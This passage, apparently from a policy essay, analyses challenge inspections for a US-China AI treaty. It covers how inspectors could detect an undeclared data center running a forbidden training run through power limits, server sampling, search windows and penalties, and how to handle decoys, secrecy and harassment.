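The question to the host country should include the site's coordinates and ask what the site is for, who runs it and how much power it uses. Washington and Beijing might send it through the incident channel they announced in September 2026. If the host says the building is a bitcoin mine, the other country could ask it to direct the machines' output to an account that both can see. The rate of calculations reaching the account would show that a mine of that size existed, but the machines might be in another building.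 A false answer would raise suspicion without showing what the site was for, since a government might also lie to hide a lawful military command center.

The records could settle the matter if the site is new and has used less than the roughly 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity that a forbidden run would need even on the chips Epoch AI projects for 2028. A 200-megawatt site would use that much in a little over six days, so missing records would be a larger problem at an older site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests focusing the investigation on the suspicious site and its employees, perhaps with interviews, and then allowing more intrusive checks if doubt remains.

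Meanwhile the host could be required to limit the site to 20 megawatts, which would stretch a 14-day run to about 145 days. A technician could check this with a meter on the incoming cables, provided that both sides also watched for generators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes shutting down some or all of the suspect's computing in extreme cases. Even the 20-megawatt limit would cost nearly $9 million a day, at $2 an hour for each of 180,000 idle chips. The accuser could agree to pay this if the site turned out to be lawful, which would compensate the host and discourage careless accusations.

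Inspectors should look first for evidence that is hard to remove. A site with 200,000 chips, eight to a server, has 25,000 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, they weigh about 3,250 metric tons, enough to fill more than 160 trucks carrying 20 tons each. The MIRI draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before inspectors enter, and a hurried removal on that scale would be obvious. The model itself is easy to remove, because a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a phone.

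Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of opening every one. If a tenth of the servers were working on a forbidden run, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 96 percent (1 − 0.9^30). If only one in a hundred were, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for roughly the same probability. This assumes that inspectors choose the sample after the host can no longer change what the servers are doing, and that they can recognize forbidden work.

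If inspectors found AI chips doing only lawful inference, the host would have broken the duty to declare the site but not the limit on training. A late declaration and a permanent meter would be a reasonable remedy. If they found an unfinished, forbidden training run, the host should stop it and put the saved copies of the model under joint seal. A completed model is a much harder case, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

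**Suspension** should come last and cover only part of the agreement. If the host still refused a visit after two weeks, for example, the accuser might stop sharing its own site records and bar the host's companies from part of its market until the host let inspectors in. Daley suggests penalties of this kind, starting with stricter inspections. Ending the whole agreement would remove the limits on both countries just when one of them most feared a race.

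### Delay, secrets and harassment

A week is too long if the forbidden activity takes hours. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower, and the same site could cross it in about three and a half hours, too quickly for any consultation to catch it in time. The draft also bans unmonitored clusters, so the undeclared chips would be a breach even if they had done no training. A rule against undeclared chips therefore suits a slow dispute procedure better than a rule against training alone.

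Faster sensors may do little to settle a dispute sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that saving a few hours on a technical test may not matter if clarification and political deliberation take days. The temporary power limit matters more, because it keeps a cheater from gaining much during the talks. The limit works only if the host accepts it, but a refusal on the fourth day would still give the accuser some information before the run ended.

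Inspections could reveal the host's model designs, customers' data or military work. The safest test would return only a yes or no. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm, though not a large model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center that both countries have checked, where software could examine secret records without showing them to either side. They think this could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on managed access, and some disputes about military sites would probably remain unresolved.

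Frequent challenges could become a form of harassment, or a way to spy on a competitor. The draft treaty's limit of 20 challenges a year would be generous if monitoring raised only two false alarms a year, the lower figure in the opening section's example. At the higher figure of 104, the parties would have to settle at least 84 through private questions and records, without requesting a visit.

A cheater could also exploit a limit on visits by building decoys. Suppose a country built 39 empty halls with transformers and fans in addition to one real secret site. If all 40 looked equally suspicious, 20 visits would have only a 50 percent chance of including the real one. Unused sites should therefore count as suspicious only if they draw power, and the limit should no longer protect a country caught building decoys.

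A clean inspection may also change fewer minds than it should. If an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a site holds a forbidden run, and the inspection would catch 90 percent of such runs, a clean result should lower that chance to about 9 percent. It should hardly change the official's estimate of the chance that the country is cheating somewhere else. No number of visits will satisfy an accuser who treats every clean result as proof of better concealment, as some American analysts did with Iraq. The parties should therefore write down before the visit which findings would clear the site, and publish at least that list afterward.

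The risk of collapse is also a reason to tolerate some remaining doubt. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* describes a breakdown of the agreement as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. That judgment depends on Plan A's assumption that hidden chips would take many years to become decisive. For a site as large as the one in the example, the covert project could be the greater danger.

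Clear procedures won't help if the parties don't trust the people who apply them. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if the United States and China both feared uncontrolled AI, they would have conflicting interests on questions such as the inspection of military-linked sites. Joint work before a crisis might narrow some of those differences. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) look for ways to turn broad goals into claims that both countries can check through human oversight, technical proof or infrastructure design. They also look for ways to develop these methods so that both countries trust them, and say that practical arrangements still need research and testing.

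Governments could test the procedure at the same time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose powers and precedents let states close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. For challenge inspections, that could mean a few compulsory practice visits each year to declared data centers chosen by lot. Inspectors and hosts would learn how long access takes and which secrets need protecting, and foreign inspectors would already have been inside data centers before their first visit to a suspected site.
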